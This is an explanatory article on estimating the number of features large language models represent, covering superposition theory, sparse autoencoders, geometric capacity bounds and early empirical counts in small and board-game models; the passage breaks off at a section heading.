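# Estimates of how many features large language models represent

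## Features, dimensions and what is being counted

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Its number of entries is the layer's dimension, d. The dimension is modest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly covers two small models with 512 and 1,024 entries per vector. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, whose vectors still have fewer than 5,000 entries.

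Large language models can write about far more things than a single layer has dimensions. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents as a unit, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Many researchers believe that a single layer represents far more features than it has dimensions. How many more is unsettled, and the estimates rest on very different kinds of evidence, from theorems about geometry to dictionaries of millions of directions fitted to real activations.

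Features are hard to count partly because "feature" can be defined in different ways. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" is one, and the number of features has no limit. If only concepts that people understand are features, the count leaves out anything a model has learned that people have not. They tentatively used a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This avoids both problems, but it makes the count depend on a network that nobody has built.

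### The linear representation hypothesis

To count features inside an activation vector, one needs an assumption about what a feature looks like there. Nearly all the estimates rely on the linear representation hypothesis, on which the vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In the notation of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, with x for the activation vector:

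$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Each a_i is a fixed direction in the d-dimensional space, each z_i is the strength of feature i on the present input, and M, the quantity of interest, is the number of features in the model. Peng and colleagues use the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. Its vector would contain some amount of the directions for tennis, each player, events in England and decisive victories. Almost every other z_i would be zero. Their formal version includes this sparsity by allowing at most K features on any one input, with K much smaller than M.

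The hypothesis allows features to be complex properties of the text. Detecting that a headline is about tennis, for example, may take several layers of nonlinear computation. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from features to vector is linear.

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), later pointed out that this formulation combines two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine by addition and that a stronger presence of a feature means a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considers the second claim more fundamental, and it allows features whose values form a circle or another continuous shape in several dimensions. The second claim may also have exceptions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that seem to encode a coordinate or a trigonometric value along a direction,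 where a longer vector does not mean that more of something is present. If only part of what a layer represents fits the sum, M is the number of features in that part.

M would also mean little if the same vectors broke up equally well into many different sets of features. Peng and colleagues prove that they do not if the sum is exact, the directions are spread out enough that no two sparse combinations produce the same vector, and the inputs cover every combination of K features in sufficient variety. Under these conditions, any set of fewer than M directions that reproduces every vector must use at least 2K of them on some input. They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes the word for the pair and another word to cancel the sidewalk.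 The theorem makes M a definite number if the hypothesis holds exactly, but whether real activations come close enough to an exact sum has to be tested empirically.

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for d directions at right angles to one another, so a model with d features or fewer could give each feature a direction at right angles to the rest. The linear representation hypothesis allows this, since it does not require the number of features, M, to be larger than d. Superposition is the further claim that M exceeds d, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles.

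The smallest instructive case represents three features as arrows of length one in a plane, set 120 degrees apart. A feature is read by projecting the combined vector onto that feature's arrow and replacing any negative result with zero (an operation called a ReLU). If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU replaces the two negative values with zero, so the readings are exactly right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also uses this arrangement to show where the method fails. If all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when no feature is present. If two features are present at strength 1, each reads as ½, and if one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, its reading is zero.

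The scheme works as long as features seldom coincide. If the three features occur independently and each is present on 1 percent of inputs, two or more coincide on about 0.03 percent of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is present half the time. The fraction of inputs on which a feature is present is called its prevalence, and crowding features together causes few problems when prevalence is low.

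Small networks do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never represented more features than dimensions.

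The ReLU matters to the definition of superposition too, because a feature that no later layer could recover hardly counts as represented. Shi and colleagues therefore require both overlapping directions and a decoder that restores every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Whether a representation meets this definition can depend on the kind of decoder allowed. For example, suppose two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, and each is present on 1 percent of inputs. A decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are.

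Overlaps of −½ are large because a plane has little room for separate directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a very large number of directions can all be nearly at right angles to one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, under reasonable assumptions about sparsity. This capacity is not evidence that models actually represent that many features.

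Superposition first became attractive as an idea because single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, since some features must share neurons if there are more features than neurons. But the observation is weak evidence by itself, because neurons can respond to several features even without crowding. Shi and colleagues note that when two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees away from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

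### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers know the features in advance in an artificial experiment, but not in a trained language model, where they usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on activation vectors from one place in the language model. It has a dictionary of N entries, called latents, each with its own direction.

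An SAE handles a vector x in two steps. The encoder computes a number for each latent, by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Most of the numbers come out as zero, and the few that do not make up the sparse code c. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction g_i by its number and adds everything up, together with a constant vector b:

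$$\hat{x} = c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2 + \dots + c_N g_N + b$$

Apart from the constant, this has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with the learned g_i in place of the unknown a_i. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss small, averaged over many vectors, where the directions have length one:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N)$$

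The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the code. The researcher sets λ to choose how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers in the code for each input and sets the others to zero.

The best-known large example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The average number of latents active per token, called L0, was below 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was at most 0.35. FVU is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the mean squared distance of the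 activations from their average.

Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2 percent of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. Some of these latents may fire very rarely rather than never, since one that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37 percent chance of staying inactive throughout such a sample.

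### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The researchers chose the size of the largest Claude dictionary, 34 million latents, before training. The number of live latents in that dictionary, roughly 12 million, is a measurement, and Olah later put it at 13 million. Fewer than 300 are active at a time, so an average live latent fires on at most about one token in 39,000.

Inspecting a dictionary does not show how many distinct features of the model those live latents correspond to. Several latents may cover pieces of one feature, one latent may blend two features that tend to occur together, and some may match nothing that the model uses. A plausible description of when a latent fires does not establish that it corresponds to a feature of the model. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several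 common evaluations. They also cite a caution from the Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

The last number is M itself, which includes every feature the dictionary missed. Older papers, such as the one by Templeton and colleagues, blur these distinctions by calling the latents "features". But Cunningham and colleagues used separate symbols for the network's unknown features and the dictionary's learned entries.

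An SAE with more latents than dimensions does not by itself prove superposition, because researchers choose the number of latents. Cunningham and colleagues set the ratio of latents to dimensions with a parameter, R. When R is 2, a layer with 512 dimensions gets 1,024 latents, whatever the layer contains. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) lists "more latents than dimensions" among the assumptions built into the design.

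Even a count of live latents above d would not prove superposition. For example, a 512-dimensional layer might have exactly 512 features, all at right angles, and an SAE with latents to spare. If two of the features often appear together, each with strength 1, two separate latents represent the pair with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One additional latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs the same vector with a single activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favors a third latent for a frequent pair, and enough such pairs would push the number of live latents past 512 without any superposition. Showing superposition with an SAE requires showing that more than d of its latents match distinct features of the model. The number of such latents would also be a lower bound on M.

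### One layer or the whole model

An SAE is trained on vectors from one place in the model, so an estimate based on it applies only to that place. The middle-layer vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A feature that an early layer writes there can remain in many later layers, and SAEs trained on each of those layers may each have a latent for it. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, trained on every layer of two models and selected layers of a third, so adding up their latents would count many features repeatedly.

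The middle layer also lacks features that the model computes only in later layers, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features are split across several layers. They call this cross-layer superposition and had no solution for it. They did not estimate the total number of features, for the middle layer or for the model. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and that extracting every feature in every layer by their method would take far more computing power than training the model had. They also did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders cannot say how many times d even the 12 million live latents amount to.

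The useful comparison is usually between M and d at the same layer, because superposition is a claim about a single vector space.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers use "dark matter" in two senses to describe what SAEs fail to capture. In Anthropic's bulletin, Olah used it for features so rare that no dictionary has yet picked them up, and suggested that these could be the vast majority of features. For example, Claude could answer questions about individual street corners in San Francisco, but its dictionary had latents for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. A clearer name for such features is undetected rare features. Engels and colleagues used the term for the part of the activation vectors that the SAE does not reproduce, x − x̂, which is better called unexplained error.

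An SAE's FVU can be almost unrelated to the number of features it has missed. A billion undetected features, each present on one token in ten billion, would add on average a tenth of a feature to each token. Missing them would barely raise the FVU, even though they would add a billion to M. An SAE can also leave a large error without missing any features, for instance because the penalty on activity makes it underestimate the strength of the features it has found. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this defect in their own dictionaries.

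Any estimate of M therefore has to use a dictionary's contents to infer what the model represents, including features too rare for the dictionary to have found. The unexplained error is a tempting guide to what is missing, but people interpret it in opposite ways. If it consists of features that a larger dictionary would find, it is evidence for superposition on an even greater scale. If no sum of sparse directions can capture it, it is evidence against treating the activation vector as such a sum, which is the assumption behind counting features.

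## How many features could fit in a layer

Superposition relies on directions that overlap slightly, and geometry gives a first idea of how many could fit in a layer. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) connects this question to sphere packing and to the spherical codes of coding theory. Below, m is a number of features that could fit, while M is still the number that a model actually represents.

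### Directions that overlap a little

The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. If the cosine is 0.1, a feature present at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the measured strength of the other.

A standard argument shows that a large set of directions can keep every overlap below a chosen limit, ε. Suppose that coin tosses decide whether each of the d entries of each direction is +1/√d or −1/√d. Every direction then has length one, and the cosine between any two is an average of d random signs. Such an average is rarely far from zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random numbers, limits the probability that it lies further than ε from zero:

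$$P(|\text{cosine}| > \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2)$$

A set of m directions has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below m² exp(−dε²/2). If this number is at most 1, some outcome of the coin tosses has no such pair at all. Solving for m gives the number of directions that certainly fit:

$$m = \exp(d\varepsilon^2/4)$$

The estimate depends heavily on ε. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1, roughly seven times the number of dimensions. At ε = 0.2 it gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. At ε = 0.05 it gives 13, which is useless because 4,096 directions fit with no overlap.

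These numbers are lower bounds. Choosing the directions one at a time, and discarding any candidate that overlaps too much with an earlier one, raises the bound to half of exp(dε²/2). At ε = 0.1, that is about 390 million directions instead of 28,000. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that the exponent cannot exceed dε² by more than a factor of roughly log(1/ε). Mathematicians therefore know the exponent fairly well, but a factor of two in it can change the count from thousands to hundreds of millions.

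A 2026 forum post, *How much superposition is there*, uses a softer criterion, the largest overlap that an average direction has with any other. The author credits the mathematics to the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the formula against simulations with up to 32,768 directions. The formula gives an overlap of about 0.08 for 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, which is less interference than the 0.16 or so it gives for 100,000 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, an early language model. The author chose 10 trillion as an upper limit on the number of concepts because it is roughly one per token of training text.

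### Reading many features at once

Overlaps between pairs are only part of the problem, because a layer represents several features at a time and their interference adds up. Suppose that at most K features are present on any input. Compressed sensing, the part of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from a small number of measurements, has an answer for this case. Results from 2006 by Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others show that a vector can store the features exactly if

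$$d = O\!\left(K\log\frac{m}{K}\right)$$

where the O hides a constant factor. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose K features out of m is itself about K log(m/K), so the required dimension grows in step with the information needed to name the active features. With K = 50, the expression K log(m/K) is about 500 for a million features and about 1,200 for a trillion. Doubling the number of features adds only about 35. Even after multiplication by a moderate constant, these figures are within the range of real layers.

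To recover the features this way, the decoder has to search through all the combinations of strengths that would produce the vector and pick the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. A neuron in the next layer only takes one weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a fixed function to the result. Elhage and colleagues treated this kind of access as a consequence of linear representation, since a neuron can "select" any feature that has its own direction.

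Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng, who also proved the uniqueness theorem for sparse sums, separate the two ideas in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear accessibility requires more than a sum of feature directions a_i: each feature must also have a fixed reading direction b_i, whose weighted sum with the vector comes within some tolerance t of the feature's true strength. They require this for every input with at most K features present, each with a strength between −1 and 1. They prove that a dimension on the order of K² log m is enough, and that a dimension on the order of

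$$\frac{K^2}{\log K}\,\log\frac{m}{K}$$

is necessary. The number of features can still grow exponentially with d, but each additional active feature costs much more than it does in ordinary compressed sensing.

The proof that K² log m dimensions are enough uses the random directions from above, with b_i equal to a_i. The reading of feature i is then its true strength plus the interference from the other active features:

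$$\langle a_i, x\rangle = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\langle a_i, a_j\rangle$$

If every overlap is below t/K, any K or fewer of them add up to less than t, even if they all shift the reading in the same direction. Setting ε = t/K in the random-direction formula gives a dimension of 4K² log m / t².

The lower bound is harder to prove because the reading directions need not equal the feature directions. Garg and colleagues consider an m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of feature j on the reading of feature i. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed d, because every reading passes through a d-dimensional vector. Alon's theorem shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains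 a pair that interferes by more than t/K.

One interfering feature would not spoil a reading, so the proof has to show that many features interfere with the same one. Garg and colleagues draw a network with one point per feature and a line between each interfering pair. Every large group of points includes two joined by a line, so the network must have many lines by Turán's theorem, a classical result about such networks. Some feature must therefore have at least 2K others that interfere with its reading. At least K of these push the reading in the same direction, and an input with those K features present shifts it by more than t.

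Adding a constant and an increasing activation function such as the ReLU does not change this growth rate, at least if the features are either present or absent and the tolerance is below one half. Garg and colleagues also show that the feature directions do not have to be nearly at right angles to each other. "Cat" and "happy" could have similar directions and still be perfectly readable, provided that the reading direction for each is at right angles to the feature direction of the other. Such arrangements need longer vectors, so if all the vectors have a length close to one, the feature directions must again be nearly at right angles.

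### Worst cases and typical cases

The number of features guaranteed to fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it is tiny at realistic sizes. With 50 active features and a tolerance of 0.5, the point at which a feature at strength 1 and an absent one can give the same reading, every overlap must be below 0.01. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the random-direction formula then gives exp(0.1), or about 1.1 directions. A guarantee for a million features would require about 550,000 dimensions. The lower bound does not determine how many features the best arrangement could hold in 4,096 dimensions, because it has an unspecified constant.

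The requirement is demanding because it covers even the worst combinations of features. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 50 that overlap most with a given feature have an average cosine of about 0.064 with it. If those 50 features were present together at strength 1, the given feature's reading would be about 3.2 even though it was absent. If 50 features are picked without regard to their directions, their positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. Each overlap has a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.016, and the sum of K overlaps has a typical size of √(K/d), or about 0.11 for 50 features.

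Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this observation into a theorem. For a fixed set of K active features and random directions, the interference on any one reading exceeds t with a probability of at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2K}\right)$$

Getting all m readings right with probability 1 − δ then takes a dimension of (2K/t²) log(2m/δ). The dimension now grows with K rather than K², as in compressed sensing, even though the reading is linear, but some combinations of features may now fail. Averaging the theorem's guarantee over all combinations implies that some arrangement of directions works for at least a fraction 1 − δ of them.

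The figures below use d = 4,096 and t = 0.5 in both formulas, with δ = 0.01 for the typical case.

| Active features (K) | Typical interference, √(K/d) | m readable on every input | m readable for 99% of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 28,000 | about 10⁴² |
| 10 | 0.05 | 13 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.9 | 660 million |
| 50 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 140 |

The typical-case guarantee is much better with 20 active features, but with 50 it also falls below the 4,096 directions that fit without any overlap. This is partly because the bound is conservative. If the interference follows a bell curve, the figure for 50 active features rises from 140 to about 1,650, which is still below the dimension. The larger problem is that adding features increases the chance of at least one false reading. If an average of one false reading per input is acceptable, the same bell curve allows about 165,000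 features. A layer's capacity therefore depends on how many features are active and how many false readings later layers can tolerate, as well as on its dimension.

Vompa tested the bell-curve approximation on artificial data with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, running 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation came close to the observed failure rates when failures were rare. Language models may behave differently, because training does not place features at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to read. The same overlap could make them harder to read in a text about Christmas in July. Features weaker than strength 1 also interfere less than the table assumes. Vompa calls the connection between the theorem and real language models speculative.

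A model might also avoid the limits on linear reading by recovering its features in several steps, estimating some, subtracting their contribution and repeating. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can carry out such procedures. A model that does this could pack features more densely than a standard SAE can detect, since the SAE's encoder makes only one linear reading per latent. Vompa compared SAEs with different encoders on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by replacing the model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions. A standard TopK encoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.10. An encoder that picked out one latent at a time raised it by only 0.04, but another iterative encoder, run for 16 rounds, raised it by 0.13. These mixed results suggest that better decoding can help, but they don't show that the model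 itself packs features more densely than a standard SAE can detect.

### Computing takes more room than storing

The capacity results so far apply to features that are already in the vector, but a layer also has to compute new features from earlier ones. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that a network can compute far fewer features than it can store. For the tasks they consider, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

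In one of these tasks, each output feature is present exactly when two particular input features are both present. For instance, "French cooking" might require both "France" and "food". The network's weights have to specify which pair belongs to which output. A given collection of m pairs can be assigned to the outputs in m! ways, and each assignment needs different weights, so the weights must hold about m log m bits. A layer connecting n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, m log m cannot exceed a constant multiple of n².

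For example, a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 16 bits per weight holds 268 million bits, enough to specify about 12 million such outputs. That is about 3,000 times the dimension, but far fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁷ directions available at overlaps of 0.2. Adler and Shavit show that the growth rate stays the same if the network gets a fixed fraction of the test inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below one half.

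Storing features takes fewer resources than computing with them because random directions are good enough for storage and don't have to encode how the features relate, whereas computing requires the weights to record each of those relations. Garg and colleagues note the related restriction that a following layer with d₂ neurons takes only d₂ linear readings, so it cannot give each of an exponential number of features its own neuron.

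Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach their limit, using on the order of √m log m neurons. Their basic method assigns a random group of neurons to each output. Each of the output's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the group. The layer then subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, so the group stays active only if both inputs are present. Overlap between groups causes weak false activity, which further steps average out and remove. However, the construction is meant for inputs with very few active features. Its size grows exponentially with the number of active features, so it would be impractical with 50.

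The upper limit applies only to features that are either present or absent, and it counts the same outputs in a different order as a different task. Without that distinction, the proof that allows for errors gives a weaker limit, on the order of n². The theorem also covers an architecture that must be able to learn almost any set of pairings, but a particular set with a regular pattern could take fewer bits to describe. Adler and Shavit outline how the argument might extend to large language models but do not prove that it does.

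They nevertheless conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. A model with 8 billion parameters would then compute billions of features across all its layers. This figure follows from the reasoning about bits as an upper limit, but using it as an estimate of what the model contains also requires assuming that the model uses most of the capacity its parameters provide.

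### Whether models run near capacity

Estimating M from capacity requires assuming that training uses all of that capacity. Katta (2024) relies on this assumption in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* to argue that, if equally good models learn the same features, superposition cannot be a complete theory of how models represent features.

The argument starts from the finding that a model's performance depends mostly on its number of parameters and very little on its shape. Suppose two models trained on the same text have the same number of parameters and perform equally well, but one is twice as wide and has a quarter as many layers. The wider model has half as many neurons, so if both have learned the same features, it must pack in twice as many features per neuron. Tighter packing requires rarer features, but how rare a feature is depends on the training text, which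 is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either the theory of superposition is incomplete or the two models have learned different features.

There is no contradiction if both models have room to spare. A commenter on the forum version of the note raised this objection, suggesting that a model might run out of meaningful features long before it runs out of space for them. Katta called this a great point and said that near-capacity operation had been a default assumption. Katta had not seen evidence that real models have spare room, and added that whether they do would affect estimates of the number of features. Another weakness is that the argument divides the features among the layers as if none persisted from one layer to the next in the residual stream.

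The amount of training text gives some reason to doubt that geometry is what limits the number of features. If one concept per training token is a generous maximum, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could never use 6 × 10¹⁷ directions. But that figure accounts only for overlaps between pairs. With 50 features active at full strength and almost no tolerance for errors, a few thousand features could fill a layer of 4,096 dimensions. Even if models do run near capacity, M can't be known without measuring how many features are active and how much interference the model tolerates.

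Evidence from trained networks is limited. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a toy network trained to compute many pairwise combinations does not approach Adler and Shavit's limits. The experimenters deliberately gave the network plenty of parameters and restricted only its neurons, so the result indicates little about language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that four families of open language models are in strong superposition, meaning that each model represents all its features but the features overlap. It predicts that the average squared overlap should fall in inverse proportion to a model's width, as should the prediction loss, and the open models fit this pattern.

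This is evidence that M exceeds d, but it doesn't show by how much. The average squared overlap is at least about 0.9/d when there are ten times as many directions as dimensions, and 1/d when there are a million times as many and they are random. A layer with 40,000 features and one with 4 billion could therefore look almost the same by this measure.

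## Counting planted features, and the first counts in small models

Neither geometry nor the average overlap between directions determines M. Another approach is to train SAEs of many sizes and look for a change when the dictionary becomes as large as the set of features. To learn what that change would look like, researchers first built artificial activation vectors from directions they had chosen.

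### 512 directions in 256 dimensions

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran this experiment in 2022 for a report by the AI safety company Conjecture, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The SAE work of Cunningham and colleagues later grew out of this report.

The three researchers drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, so M was twice d. Each artificial vector was a sum of about five of these directions, scaled by random strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were much more common than others. They also wanted the features to be correlated, but their procedure correlated only the features' frequencies. With those fixed, each feature appeared independently of the others.

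To score an SAE, they found the latent closest to each planted direction and averaged the cosines. They called this the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j\,\cos(a_i, g_j)$$

A score of 1 means every planted direction has an exact match in the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.19. Surplus latents don't affect the score, so a dictionary with many duplicates can still score 1.

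SAEs with 512 latents recovered the planted directions when the sparsity penalty λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times larger also recovered nearly all of them, but larger dictionaries needed a larger λ. Other researchers reproduced the result, including in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), which released its code because the original code was proprietary.

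A real model has no planted directions to compare against, so Conjecture looked for other signs that a dictionary was the right size. One was dead latents, which should appear when a dictionary has more latents than there are features. They almost never appeared in dictionaries of 512 or fewer latents. Another sign was a plateau in the loss. With a large enough dictionary, raising λ makes little difference over a wide range, and then the reconstruction suddenly gets much worse. The researchers found it hard to determine the right dictionary size from this plateau.

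The third sign was agreement between dictionaries, measured by the MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the planted directions. Two SAEs with 512 latents should both learn the planted directions and therefore match. An SAE with 1,024 latents should learn the same directions and leave the rest of its latents dead, which doesn't lower the MMCS when a smaller dictionary is compared with it. If both dictionaries are too large, both have dead latents pointing in unrelated directions, and the MMCS falls. The researchers also expected poor agreement from a dictionary that was too small, because it would blend features together or learn only the most common ones. Agreement with larger dictionaries would then peak when the smaller dictionary had M latents, and they reported that it did.

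The argument is weakest for dictionaries that are too small. If a dictionary with 256 latents learns the 256 most common features exactly, it agrees perfectly with every larger dictionary that has also learned them. The report's plot appears to show the highest agreement at about half the true size. High agreement therefore suggests that a dictionary has found real directions, but it may have found only some of them.

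### The first counts in real models

The same researchers then trained a language model with 31 million parameters and six layers on Wikipedia text, and fitted SAEs with up to 102,400 latents to the activations of its neurons. The results were very different from those for the artificial data. Even the largest dictionary had no dead latents. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and was fairly flat at around 32,000, but it had no clear peak. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4.

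Conjecture called the absence of dead latents "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features in superposition. The SAEs reconstructed neuron activations with 1,024 entries, so the relevant ratio would be about 100 features per dimension. Using the dimension of the model's residual stream (d = 256) instead would give about 400.

The absence of dead latents could also have come from the loss, which divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents. At the same λ, the penalty for activating a latent was therefore 200 times smaller in the largest dictionary than in one of 512. Unless the researchers raised λ enough to compensate, surplus latents could have stayed alive because the penalty on them was so small. One author later regretted dividing the penalty this way.

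The researchers distrusted the number themselves. They suspected that the SAEs were too small or had not trained for long enough, that real activations contain noise, and that a feature might correspond to a spread of directions rather than a single one. Their artificial data had only twice as many features as dimensions, and its feature directions could have negative entries, while real neuron activations are mostly positive. In a later comment, one of the researchers strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained and regretted publishing a specific figure, because many people had read too much into it.

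A follow-up in early 2023 gave a far lower ratio. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge planted 512 features in 64 dimensions and compared the results with those from a tiny language model whose layers had 64 neurons each. This time the two sets of plots looked much more alike. The researchers estimated that one layer had 512 to 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension, but called this estimate "very, very" tentative. They thought about 600 were easy to label. One latent, for example, responded to the period after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But they also published labels for a random sample of 31 latents, and marked six of these as responding, or possibly responding, to unrelated things.

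The next count came from Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023) describes two SAEs that its author trained separately on the 2,048 neurons of one layer. If a latent in one SAE had a close match in the other, the author took this as evidence of a real feature. One latent with a match of 0.99 responded to dollar signs that open a mathematical formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Adding the word "sold", which suggests money, to the text sharply reduced the latent's activation. The author examined the 70 best-matched latents for about two minutes each.

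The 600 features are fewer than a third of the layer's dimensions, so the count alone does not show superposition. The post also gives an expected total of 8,000 to 16,000 features, or 4 to 8 per dimension, but does not derive it.

Matching could also err in both directions. The author later trained dictionaries on more data and found meaningful latents that had no counterpart in another dictionary. One of the author's dictionaries also seemed mostly to have learned individual neurons. Two such dictionaries would match perfectly, even though neurons are at right angles to one another and there are only d of them. The author checked whether the dollar-sign latent was just a neuron and found that it drew on between 3 and 80 neurons, or possibly several hundred.

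### Models that play board games

Nobody can list the features that a model trained on ordinary text should have. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two models for which they could list at least some features, one trained on 16 million transcripts of chess games and the other on 20 million of Othello games. The transcripts contained only moves, but earlier work had shown that such models represent the state of the board, so a natural list of features is which piece is on which square. This gives 64 × 12 = 768 properties in chess and 64 × 2 = 128 in Othello.

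The models had 512 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents, many more than the number of properties. For each property, Karvonen and colleagues found the latent that best predicted it and calculated its F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active exactly when the property holds and falls if the latent is inactive when the property holds or active when it doesn't. They called the average of these best scores coverage.

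| | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Coverage, best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Coverage, linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whole-board reconstruction, best SAE | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Coverage is an average over properties, so a score of 0.48 could come from perfect latents for some properties and poor ones for the rest, or from mediocre latents for all of them. It does not mean that the SAE found 48 percent of the features. The linear probes, which are classifiers trained separately for each property on labeled examples, show that the information was in the vectors.

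Much of the board was in the SAEs' code too. The researchers reconstructed the whole board by finding latents that were at least 95 percent reliable for a piece being on a given square, then predicting that piece whenever any of those latents was active. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces counts toward this score, although it matches any single piece on a single square poorly. The SAEs had therefore captured most of the board but divided it up differently from the researchers' list, so counting their latents would not give the number of properties on that list. The model itself may not divide the board as the researchers did, either.

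The chess result also bears on superposition. Excluding pawns on the first and last rows, where they cannot stand, leaves 736 properties, and linear probes read them well from 512 dimensions. We would expect this if M exceeds d, but it isn't proof, because fewer than 736 separate directions might be enough. The properties constrain one another, since two pieces cannot share a square, and each probe only has to separate two cases, whether a property is present or absent.

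### Setting the sparsity

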